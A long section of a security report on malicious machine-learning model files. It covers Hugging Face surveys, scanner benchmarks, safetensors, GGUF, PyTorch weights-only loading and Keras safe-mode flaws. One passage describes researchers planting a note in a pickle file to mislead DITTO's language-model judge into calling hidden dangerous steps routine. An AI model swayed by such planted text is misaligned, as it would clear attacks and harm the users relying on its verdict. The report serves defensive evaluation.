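Hugging Face's labels are also poor evidence of malice. In the sample of new repositories, the hub had labeled 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", while 685 had no valid label, so nearly a third of the pickle files carried a warning. Qin and colleagues read the pickle instructions of all the "unsafe" files and all those without a valid label, and found nothing malicious. Most of the "unsafe" files were YOLO models that use getattr for ordinary reasons.

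The researchers did not inspect the 8,838 files labeled "safe" or "caution", so the survey can't rule out a malicious file among them. The unlabeled files are also worrying because even a very popular file can lack a scan result. One of them, from IBM's Granite family of models, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

Casey and colleagues found in 2024 that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of the files they considered unsafe, 5,137 out of 13,466. These were files in certain formats, including some that the hub's pickle scanner was never meant to check, and nearly all of them contained nothing malicious. The figure therefore doesn't show that the hub missed 62% of dangerous files, but it does matter to anyone who takes a missing warning as a sign that a file can't run code.

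The largest count of flagged models comes from Protect AI, a company that sells scanning. According to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025), its scanner had covered 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 1, 2025, and had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. Protect AI flags any code execution regardless of its purpose, reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is sensible for a customer deciding what to block, but it makes the total nearly useless as an estimate of malware.

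Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used the same company's database and found 16,977 flagged models in January 2026, a third of the earlier number. Neither source explains the drop. Protect AI's total includes issues that are merely suspicious, so the later figure may cover a narrower category.

Many developers don't avoid flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found references to 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%. One of these, a model that classifies the sentiment of text, has been flagged because its pickle file can execute code, yet it has more than 655,000 downloads and its name appears in 449 code repositories. The researchers also examined recurring patterns in the code around such models and found no step that checked where a model came from.

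Nguyen and colleagues call these models "vulnerable", which is fair if it means that their format or design could let code run. The models don't necessarily contain an attack. Finding a model's name in a program is weak evidence that anyone loads the model. Still, developers who ignore thousands of harmless warnings will probably ignore a real one too.

### How many files are malicious

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 they analyzed, or about one in 7,800. Working with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, they ran their detection system for three months on the company's own mirror of Hugging Face. The system searched for files with suspicious functions, then traced what the code did with them, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. The tracing and manual review removed many false alarms. For example, the initial search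 found 3,775 uses of getattr in model files, and none was malicious.

Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a close relative. The other 15 used Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras framework that lets a model contain Python code. "Proof of concept" was one of the researchers' main categories, so the 91 seem to include some harmless demonstrations. At least ten came from a single account, star23, whose reverse shells resembled the one in goober2. The number of malicious models can therefore be much higher than the number of attackers.

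Casey and colleagues (2024) found a higher rate: 14 of the 12,973 files they traced were malicious, or about one in 930. They loaded each file, recorded what it did and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand. The higher rate is surprising because they chose the most-downloaded repositories, which should have fewer malicious files. With a count this small, a few misjudged files would change the rate considerably. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that 84% of the models this method flagged were false positives, so the count relies heavily on the manual review. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Qin and colleagues rechecked a collection of models that other researchers had classed as malicious, and removed one because it did nothing harmful.

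In the most recent count, Ali and Case ran 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and recorded each model's requests to the operating system. They counted a model as malicious only if it visibly did something harmful. They found 41, all among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those.

The other 40,000 models came from ModelScope and Kaggle, a data science site, and none was malicious. At Hugging Face's rate, about 16 of them would have been. Malicious models may well be rarer on those hubs, but attackers often upload them in batches, and a six-week period can easily fall between two batches. Later that year, ModelScope removed accounts belonging to the cryptomining campaign.

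Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One is apparently the fake Qwen2 model found in March. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it to an outside server. The remaining 39 were probably tests and demonstrations, though Ali and Case do not say so. If they were, about one new Hugging Face model in 50,000 was a real attack.

The samples behind the 2024 rate of one in 7,800 and the 2026 rate of one in 2,600 are too different to show that malicious models have become three times as common. Ali and Case looked at recent uploads, while Zhao and colleagues looked at everything still on the hub, including models from 2022. Hugging Face had already removed some malicious models, so Zhao and colleagues could not count them. Such removals may also explain part of the increase they saw between 2022 and mid-2024, because older malicious models had more time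 to disappear before the survey.

### What the surveys miss

These surveys cover only public files, and Zhao and colleagues excluded about 55,000 models because access was restricted. Nobody outside a company can count the models on its internal servers, including copies of models the hub has since deleted. Copies also end up inside other software. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 software packages connected with flagged models, and five projects that distribute the sentiment classifier inside ready-made containers.

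Surveys also miss malicious files that their detectors don't look for. Qin and colleagues would have missed a pickle file with an unusual extension. Zhao and colleagues treated GGUF as a secure format, so their method would not have found any of the five malicious GGUF repositories that Düzgün reported. Düzgün did not search for pickle files.

Running the models avoids some of these problems because it can reveal malicious code however an attacker has hidden it, as long as the code runs. The four scanners that Ali and Case tried on their 41 malicious models found between 29% and 93% of them, so the same survey using one of those scanners could have reported as few as 12. But a payload can stay inactive during the test, for instance by waiting for a particular input. Ali and Case accept that their system misses such payloads and recommend combining it with scanners that read the file. Their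 system would probably also miss a chat template that asks the user to run a command.

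## Tests of model-file scanners

The scanners that Ali and Case tested differed widely in how many malicious models they caught, and results vary even more across tests that also count false alarms. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, wrongly flagged none of the harmless files it classified in one 2026 test, 5% in another and all of them in a third. The variation comes partly from the files and partly from how the testers ran the tools, so an accuracy figure means little without details of how the scanner classifies files and which files were tested.

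### How scanners decide

Most scanners read a file's pickle instructions without running them, collect the names of the functions the file would import, and compare those names with a list. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads the file as bytes without loading the model, so a payload cannot run during the scan. It looks for signs of unsafe code and rates the severity of each finding from low to critical.

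A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions can catch only the functions on that list. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a complete list would have to include dangerous functions from virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. ReversingLabs made a similar criticism of Picklescan, Hugging Face's tool, after two malicious models got past it, calling such lists "not scalable or adaptable" (quoted in CyberScoop).

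Trail of Bits, a security company, makes a scanner called Fickling that uses a list of permitted functions and treats everything else as suspect. A function can be on the list only if it can't run code directly or indirectly, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. The company looked at 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them import the same few functions, so a short list can cover most files. But the rule against reading or changing parts of other objects excludes getattr, which many legitimate YOLO models need, so even a well-made list of permitted functions will reject some harmless files.

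Picklescan uses both a forbidden list and a permitted list. It labels imported names on the first as dangerous, names on the second as safe, and all others as suspicious. Its project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, demonstrates it on a Hugging Face model called "totally-harmless-model", where it finds an import of eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Hugging Face also shows users the imports in each pickle file. This helps people who know what the functions do, but it doesn't show how the file uses them.

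ModelAudit, from the company Promptfoo, covers more kinds of files than Picklescan and Fickling. Its project page, *ModelAudit*, lists 44 scanners, including some for GGUF files and chat templates, which the other two tools don't cover. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the tool searches pickle files for dangerous functions, web addresses, passwords and hidden programs, as well as instructions such as REDUCE and NEWOBJ, which are also common in harmless models. Promptfoo says the tool takes the machine learning context into account to reduce false alarms.

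Some other tools load a file in isolation and record what it does, as Casey and colleagues did in 2024 with ModelTracer. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it has to deserialize a possibly malicious file to analyze it, which is unsafe on a user's own computer. Anyone who scans this way needs a sandbox that the payload can't escape.

A trained classifier, such as SafePickle, works without a list of functions. It learns from files that people have labeled harmless or malicious, and classifies new files by their resemblance to each group. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows the pickle instructions one by one, as the pickle machine would, but records each risky call instead of making it.

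### eBay's benchmark

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling for eBay. Its benchmark, from August 2026, consists of 170 synthetic pickle and PyTorch files in 145 families. A family is one specimen and its variants, so a renamed copy doesn't count as a second success. Seventy families are malicious, 65 are harmless, and ten are deliberately broken and have no label. The researchers ran every scanner on every file offline and checked each of the 510 results against labels fixed in advance.

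| Scanner | Malicious families caught | Malicious families without a verdict | Harmless families cleared | Harmless families wrongly flagged | Harmless families without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 |

Tests of this kind usually report precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, which is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches. A common summary of the two is F1:

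F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this test, ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 labeled families (49.6%) and identified fewer than a third of the malicious ones. Its F1 score is 1, the highest possible, if the calculation includes only the files on which it reached a verdict. It rarely hit the 60-second time limit, since 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds.

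ModelAudit caught every malicious family, but it flagged 130 of the 135 labeled families, so its alarms were little help in identifying malicious files. Its F1 score works out to 0.70, while flagging every file would score 0.68. Fickling flagged all 110 families that it judged, so its verdicts didn't separate harmless files from malicious ones.

Lan and colleagues partly defend these alarms. All of the false positives came from harmless files that rebuild custom objects using instructions that could also run an attacker's code, so a tool that warns about those instructions is correct about what the file is able to do. ModelAudit may suit an organization that wants to keep out every file with that ability, but it will be little help to one that wants to know whether it is under attack.

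In the researchers' tests, adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit made no difference when an alarm from any one tool was enough to flag a file. ModelAudit already caught all the malicious families, and the other two raised no new false alarms. A second scanner can still help when the first one fails. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan couldn't finish scanning.

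A download system could get the same benefit by rejecting every file that ModelScan flags or fails to finish scanning. On eBay's files, this rule would have blocked all 70 malicious families and 20 of the 65 harmless ones, far fewer than the 60 harmless families that ModelAudit flagged. Using ModelAudit only for the files that ModelScan couldn't finish would give the same result, since ModelAudit flagged those 20 harmless families too. The rule is easy to apply because ModelScan returns different codes for a clean scan, a failed scan and an unsupported file. Treating failed scans as clean would have let 48 malicious families through.

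The benchmark is less informative about scanners in everyday use because all the files are synthetic, nearly half are malicious, and the harmless ones include many custom objects chosen to be difficult. Lan and colleagues warn against reading the results as an estimate for real downloads. They also tested specific versions of the scanners, and these tools change often.

### How DITTO traces a file

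In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published their test of DITTO. The same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another, and DITTO tries to solve this problem in stages.

DITTO gives the file to the framework that would normally load it, such as PyTorch, and the framework finds the pickle stream. DITTO takes over just before the pickle machine would start, so it reads the same stream as the real loader. Scanners that search for the stream with their own code can miss it.

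DITTO then works through the instructions, carrying out routine ones such as putting a number on the stack. For an import, a call or a change to an object that isn't on PyTorch's list of permitted functions, it instead creates a placeholder that records the function, its arguments and any earlier placeholders it depends on. The result is a record of what the file would have done, produced without running anything risky.

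The record of how a model is rebuilt can contain thousands of steps, most of them irrelevant. DITTO keeps only the risky steps and the ones that led to them, which cut the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. In one malicious model, it reduced 258 steps to two, one that imported eval and one that called it with the attacker's code.

A language model makes the final decision. The default is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model that DITTO accesses through an outside service. The model receives the shortened record and instructions stating that a harmless file should only load a model's structure and weights. It then explains how the file uses each risky function and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious". For example, it cleared a YOLO model after determining that the file used getattr only to fetch an ordinary part of the model.

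### DITTO's results

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below exclude files that a scanner couldn't read. DITTO's figures are averages of three runs.

| Scanner | Models scanned (of 1,051) | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | F1 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
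| Picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |

DITTO clearly outperformed the three older scanners, although the test slightly favored it. The collection includes 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and that all three older scanners flagged. It also includes nine malicious files that the researchers made to expose weaknesses in those scanners, none of which could read seven of the nine files. But these 30 files are too few to explain the gap. Picklescan alone flagged more than 270 harmless models, while DITTO flagged about seven.

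Picklescan's 0% miss rate also looks better than it is because it excludes the seven malicious files that the tool couldn't read. DITTO's 0% covers all 92 malicious files, but a scanner that misses 1% of real attacks would still have about a 40% chance of catching all 92 in a random sample. These files came from earlier studies and the researchers' own work, so they represent attacks that somebody already knew about rather than a random sample of real attacks.

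DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. The missed files were obvious demonstrations that did things like print a message, so most people would probably not mind these misses much. However, the files ran commands that no legitimate model needs, and a small edit could make such a file harmful. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, DITTO made no mistakes. An organization should therefore test the scanner again if it changes the language model or the supplier updates the model.

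The shortened record, DITTO's own contribution, also improved the results. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the full record instead, false alarms rose from seven to 50, and the system could not analyze eight models.

The researchers read all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven, the language model's explanation described harmless behavior, but its verdict was still "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show the file was harmless, and the language model flagged it as a precaution. DITTO users can at least check such a verdict against the recorded steps, while Picklescan would give them only a function name.

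An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this with a note that described the dangerous steps, which were hidden among more than 800 others, as routine. DITTO still found the attack. They call the test preliminary and accept that a more skilled attempt might succeed. A conventional scanner does not have this weakness because it checks the file against a list.

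DITTO has some practical limits. The user has to know which loader the model needs, because DITTO otherwise picks one based on the file extension. The longest shortened record was about 195,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads), which is close to the limit for many language models. The default setup also sends part of each file's record to an outside company, which may rule it out for confidential models. DITTO takes four seconds per file, which is fine for someone who downloads a few models but adds up for a hub with millions of files.

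### SafePickle's classifier

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, February 2026) takes a much simpler approach. It ignores function names and calculates the share of a file's instructions that each type of pickle instruction makes up. If a file has 1,000 instructions and 20 of them are REDUCE, the value for REDUCE is 0.02. These shares are the classifier's only input. The best version was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

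The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the classifier on some and tested it on the rest. It detected 87.5% of the malicious files and correctly labeled 96.9% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 90.01%, compared with 62.75% for Fickling, the best existing scanner on these files.

That comparison seems to mix two kinds of F1 score. The classifier's rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it caught 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged four of the harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 of 82% for detecting malicious files, and averaging that with the F1 for recognizing harmless files gives the published 90.01%. Picklescan's F1 in the same table covers malicious files alone. The classifier still scores higher than Fickling, but by a smaller margin and on very few malicious files.

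SafePickle, the classifier that Ohayon and colleagues trained on their own files, did worse on the collection that Kellas and colleagues had made for PickleBall, a restricted loader. It caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones, while Picklescan caught 97.2% and cleared 92.6%. SafePickle's reported F1 of 81.22% is also lower than Picklescan's 86.79%, and it may be too high, since the published rates imply about 59% for a collection of 255 harmless and 82 malicious files. The claim that SafePickle consistently outperforms existing scanners therefore doesn't hold for new files, which are the ones a scanner has to check.

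A more basic weakness is that an attack may need only one import and one call, which change the instruction shares a lot in a small file but hardly at all in a real model with thousands of instructions. The classifier might therefore learn to recognize small, odd demonstration files and miss a payload in a full-sized model. Ohayon and colleagues list resistance to deliberately altered instruction counts as future work.

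SafePickle recognized all nine files that the researchers had built to defeat other scanners. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file, so it could be useful as an extra check, but there is little reason to rely on it alone.

### Why the tests disagree

The share of harmless files that a scanner wrongly flags varies greatly from test to test. *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, by Promptfoo engineer Chhabria, claims that the company tested its own scanner on thousands of real models and got no false positives.

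| Scanner | Maker's own test | Lan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | – | 0% | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Picklescan | – | – | 28.7% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Fickling | 1% | 100% | 99.5% | 14% | 43% |
| ModelAudit | 0% | 92% | – | – | – |

Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless PickleBall file. But Qin and colleagues' benchmark contains all but one of the PickleBall files, and ModelScan raised only about 37 false alarms on the entire benchmark, so different files can't explain the discrepancy. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious if ModelScan listed any issue, however minor, and they may have used a different version or setup. Whatever the reason, their figures for ModelScan look unreliable.

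Fickling's results probably depend on which list of permitted functions the testers used. Qin and colleagues explain that the default list permits only a few basic Python functions, such as set and bool, so almost every real model fails the scan, including harmless ones. Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine learning, which users switch on with a line of code. With that list, Fickling caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the harmless ones.

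The 99% is probably also optimistic. Trail of Bits built its list from popular Hugging Face files and took its harmless test files from Hugging Face too, and it doesn't say that it kept the two sets separate. It made the malicious test files by adding payloads to files from the harmless set. This is a fair test of whether the list blocks known dangerous functions, but it gives little evidence of how the list handles unusual models or new kinds of attack.

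ModelAudit's 0% and 92% results could both be correct, because Lan and colleagues tested it on difficult synthetic files and Promptfoo tested it on real models, most of which contain nothing unusual. But Chhabria doesn't say how many of the models used pickle or what counted as a false positive. An organization can estimate how many false alarms to expect by running the scanner on a few hundred models it already uses, with the settings it plans to keep.

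### False alarms when attacks are rare

In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, about one model in eleven is malicious. On a real hub the surveys found something more like one in several thousand, and this changes the meaning of an alarm completely. The share of alarms that are correct depends on three numbers, the share of files that are malicious (p), the share of malicious files that the scanner catches (r), and the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags (f):

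precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In an early part of their study, Qin and colleagues found that Picklescan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. If 10 of 100,000 pickle files were malicious, which is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found, and Picklescan caught all 10, it would also raise about 25,100 false alarms, and about one alarm in 2,500 would be real. At DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%, there would be about 700 false alarms, and about one alarm in 71 would be real.

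| Scanner's false-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% | 10 | about 25,100 | 0.04% |
| 0.7% | 10 | about 700 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 25,100 alarms would take one person about two years of full-time work, and 700 would take three weeks. Ten minutes is optimistic, given how much work Kellas and colleagues put into clearing a single model. People won't check thousands of files this way, so they will ignore the alarms or block every file that causes one.

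DITTO's F1 falls from 0.966 on the benchmark to about 0.03 in this example, although its error rates are the same. A high F1 on a collection with many malicious files therefore can't show that a scanner is ready to scan a whole hub.

The 25.1% figure may not apply to every collection, since it comes from models that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or labeled "unsafe". But it isn't drastically different from the share of pickle files that carried a warning in Qin and colleagues' survey of new repositories.

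A false-alarm rate that is unworkable for a hub may be acceptable for a careful user who imports few models. An office that imports 50 pickle models a year would get about 13 false alarms from Picklescan, which one person could check in a few days, and usually none from DITTO. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the chance that any of the 50 is malicious is about 0.5%. The office can also ask the publisher for a version in a safer format instead of investigating an alarm.

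### What scanning still stops

Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that current scanners label safe or can't read, as Trail of Bits, Ohayon and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues all report. Scanning still has some value because many attackers don't read security research, and some of those caught so far were careless enough to leave a reverse shell in plain text.

Existing scanners catch many malicious models. In Qin and colleagues' test, Picklescan flagged every malicious model it could read, and ModelScan flagged 76 of 83. Ohayon and colleagues want to replace these tools but accept that the tools help against well-known attacks. Their tests included five malicious files with working payloads, four of them from the case that ReversingLabs reported in 2025. Picklescan and ModelScan each caught four of the five, and Fickling caught one.

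ClamAV examined the five files themselves and caught none of them. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs, also caught none, but that test was rather unfair because the researchers only looked up each file's hash, which can't identify a file that nobody has submitted before. An ordinary virus scanner may satisfy a security control, but it is a poor substitute for one that can analyze pickle files.

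The three older tools are free and took about a quarter of a second or less per model in Qin and colleagues' test. An attacker who wants to get past them has to know how they work and test the file first, which takes effort and creates more chances for a mistake. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before anyone loads it, after training, and again before deployment, in case someone has changed the file in storage. This seems sensible, although repeating the same scan won't reveal an attack that the scanner can't recognize.

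A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a file is safe when the attacker is skilled than when the attacker is careless. It also applies only to the kinds of files that the scanner examined. The tests by Lan, Qin and Ohayon and their colleagues all used pickle-based files, so they don't measure how well any scanner finds malicious repository code or chat templates. The cryptomining campaign used repository code, and the GGUF models that carried a Windows trojan used chat templates. ModelAudit checks templates for code that tries to escape the interpreter, but the GGUF trojan's template did not need to escape it.

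## Tests of safer formats and restricted loaders

A scanner has to recognize an attack to stop it, but a data-based format or a restricted loader limits what any file can do, so it can also stop new attacks. In tests, both have done much better than scanners at stopping malicious pickles. But they protect only the step of reading the weights, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found several ways for a model to run code at another step.

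### How safetensors stores a model

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format's documentation on Docs.rs. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header. The header comes next and is written in JSON, a common text format for labeled values. It must begin with an opening brace. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

The header lists each array's name, type of number (such as 16-bit or 32-bit), shape, and two offsets that mark where the array begins and ends in the raw numbers. The header can also have a metadata entry, which may contain only text values with text labels.

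A developer's post on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, prints part of the header of a real language model:

| Part of the file | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 | The number 30,368 |
| Header | 30,368 | One entry per array. The first is "model.embed_tokens.weight", with 32-bit numbers, shape 49,152 × 576, and offsets 0 and 113,246,208 |
| Raw numbers | The rest of the file | The arrays, one after another |

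The first array has 49,152 rows of 576 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. Multiplying these three numbers gives 113,246,208, which matches the second offset. Hugging Face's loader checks this for every array and rejects the file if the lengths differ. It also checks that each array begins where the previous one ended, that the last one ends at the end of the file, and that no name appears twice. The header can't be longer than 100 megabytes, so an attacker can't tie up the loader with an enormous one.

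After these checks, the loader only has to place the numbers in arrays of the right shape. The format has no field for instructions, and the loader never uses names in the header to look up Python functions. If an attacker names an array "eval", the loader treats the word only as a label, whereas in a pickle the same word could fetch the Python function that runs text as code.

### The safetensors audit

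Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged for Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library in March 2023. Two consultants spent a week on it. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none of high severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

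The loader did have a serious gap at the time. It didn't check whether the file ended after the last array, so anyone could append data. The auditors used this to make safetensors files that were also valid Keras models, PDFs or ZIP archives. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, so a scanner might inspect one model while the user loaded the other. The audit report's own PDF is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face fixed the loader, which now rejects extra data at the end.

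An attacker could also choose array dimensions so large that their product exceeded the largest number the program could hold and wrapped around to a small one (an overflow). The file would then pass the length check and crash the program later. The attacker probably could not take over the program this way, because the library is written in Rust, which stops a program that tries to read outside an array. The auditors rated the library "strong" on memory safety but "weak" on arithmetic and on checking its input.

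Duplicate names are harder to deal with. Hugging Face's own loader rejects them, but many JSON readers silently keep only the first or last entry with a given name, so two independent safetensors loaders could build different models from the same file. Hugging Face responded by documenting the rule against duplicates, but third-party loaders can still ignore it.

The auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved by late April 2023, although some fixes were only warnings or better documentation. Hugging Face tried to fix the tenth by rejecting empty arrays but reversed the change because real PyTorch models contain them.

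*File Formats*, a teaching page, claims that the audit confirmed safetensors cannot execute arbitrary code. That overstates the result, since Dahlgren and colleagues warn that a time-limited review can't find every flaw. The format's simplicity is better evidence than the audit, because anyone can read its short description and see that it leaves no place for code. PyTorch's developers also seem convinced, as safetensors joined PyTorch's parent foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

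### What a GGUF file holds

GGUF dates from August 2023 and puts nearly everything a program needs to run a language model into one file. The file begins with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the arrays and metadata entries. Each metadata entry then has a name, a type and a value. After the metadata, a table lists the name, shape, number type and position of each array, and the raw numbers follow.

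The metadata in a GGUF file includes the name of the model's architecture, the number of layers, the vocabulary and usually the chat template. Programs such as llama.cpp have their own code for every architecture they support, so the file only has to name the architecture and the model needs no repository code. This is an advantage over safetensors. A disadvantage is that the chat template, which can be malicious, is stored in the same file as the weights. GGUF readers also ignore bytes after the last array, and one attacker hid the Windows trojan there in November 2026.

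Researchers have studied GGUF much less than pickle. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in the format, but llama.cpp, which loads GGUF files, is written in C and C++, where a missing length check can corrupt memory.

ExecuTorch is PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. In early 2026, Trail of Bits audited its C++ code for reading model files and found 42 security problems, eight of them of high severity, according to OSTIF, which arranges audits of open-source software. The safetensors audit was smaller, so the totals aren't directly comparable. ExecuTorch's files are also far more complicated than safetensors files, so it isn't surprising that the code for reading them had more serious mistakes.

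### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's restricted loader, called weights-only mode, still uses pickle but allows only a short list of functions and classes, mainly those that rebuild arrays and basic Python values. If a file references anything else, the loader stops with an error before running it. As with safetensors, the model's structure has to come from outside the file.

PyTorch 1.13 introduced the mode in late 2022, and version 2.6 made it the default. In versions 1.13 through 2.5, the user has to turn it on. Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, but PyTorch released it in January 2025.

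Kellas and colleagues tried weights-only loading on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked every malicious model but also refused 95 of the harmless ones (37.7%). They then compared the functions used by files in a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's list of allowed functions. In 219 of the repositories (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that wasn't on the list. People had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

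A user whose model fails to load can add the missing functions to the list of approved ones, but has to work out whether they are safe. The user can also turn the restriction off, and some libraries do this for them. Flair, a library for analyzing text, needs functions that PyTorch doesn't approve, so its loading function disables weights-only mode. Someone with a recent version of PyTorch may therefore be unprotected without knowing it. An organization that relies on the default should check how each of its libraries calls PyTorch.

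The restricted loader has also had flaws. A publicly listed vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a file to run code even in weights-only mode. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it. Another, CVE-2026-24747, let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10, so requiring version 2.6 or later is no longer enough.

### PickleBall's list for each library

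A single allowlist for all of PyTorch will always be too short for some libraries. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library by analyzing the library's source code.

The analysis starts from the class the finished model should belong to. If the class defines its own \_\_reduce\_\_ method, PickleBall permits the function the method returns. If not, it permits the class itself and goes on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every new class it finds. This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to run again only when the library changes.

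PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during loading and enforces the two lists. If a file imports something that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes a harmless stub and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the stub. This lets it load the many models that contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). The failures are concentrated in a few libraries:

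| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

Of the 51 models that PickleBall refused, 36 were YOLOv11 models and eight were YOLOv5 models. The researchers trace these failures to inconsistent names. A file may refer to the same component by a full name in one place and a shorter one in another, but PickleBall's list contains only the full name. This problem seems solvable with more engineering. Without the two YOLO libraries, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models (96%), compared with 157 (83%) in weights-only mode. But YOLO models are very popular, and users who can't load most of them will probably go back to ordinary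 pickle.

Blocking all 84 files is an excellent result, but they were easy to block for any loader with a list of permitted functions. The attackers had used functions such as eval, which no legitimate library in the test needed for loading. None of the files was designed to get around such a list, including the two that the researchers made themselves, which were meant to fool scanners.

An attacker who knows the list could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. PickleBall leaves some room for this. For YOLOv11, it permits 1,816 imports and 61 calls, although the models use only 63 imports and 11 calls. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack of this kind and call the possibility an open question. They had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them, so an ordinary office couldn't yet install it and leave it unattended.

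### Keras safe mode

Safetensors avoids code by leaving out the model's structure. Keras, a framework often used with TensorFlow, tries to save the whole model safely. Its current format is a ZIP archive that describes the structure in JSON. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested whether this format is safe in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (September 2025).

They call the Keras format data-based. This use of the term is broader than Qin and colleagues', because the JSON holds names of layers and functions as well as values. Keras turns these names into Python objects, much as the pickle machine does with an import instruction, so the format's safety depends on how carefully Keras checks the names.

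Keras has a setting for this called safe mode, which is on by default. It blocks Lambda layers that contain Python code. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it:

- In CVE-2025-1550, a model file could name almost any Python function as a layer, including functions that run operating-system commands. Keras 3.9 restricted the choice to trusted modules, mainly its own.
- In CVE-2025-9906, a file could use functions from those trusted modules, including one that turned safe mode off. Keras then added further checks. A JFrog researcher had independently found a related flaw, CVE-2025-8747, that let a model download files.
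- In CVE-2025-9905, Keras accepted the safe mode setting for models in the older HDF5 format but ignored it, without a warning. Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too, including the restrictions it had added for the newer format.

When the researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's open-source security team marked it as infeasible to fix and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier that Google promises to defend against attackers. The team added that the Keras developers might disagree, and they evidently did, since they fixed the flaw. Google's answer is still good guidance for anyone loading untrusted Keras models. Safe mode stops some attacks, but people who know the code well don't expect it to stop all of them.

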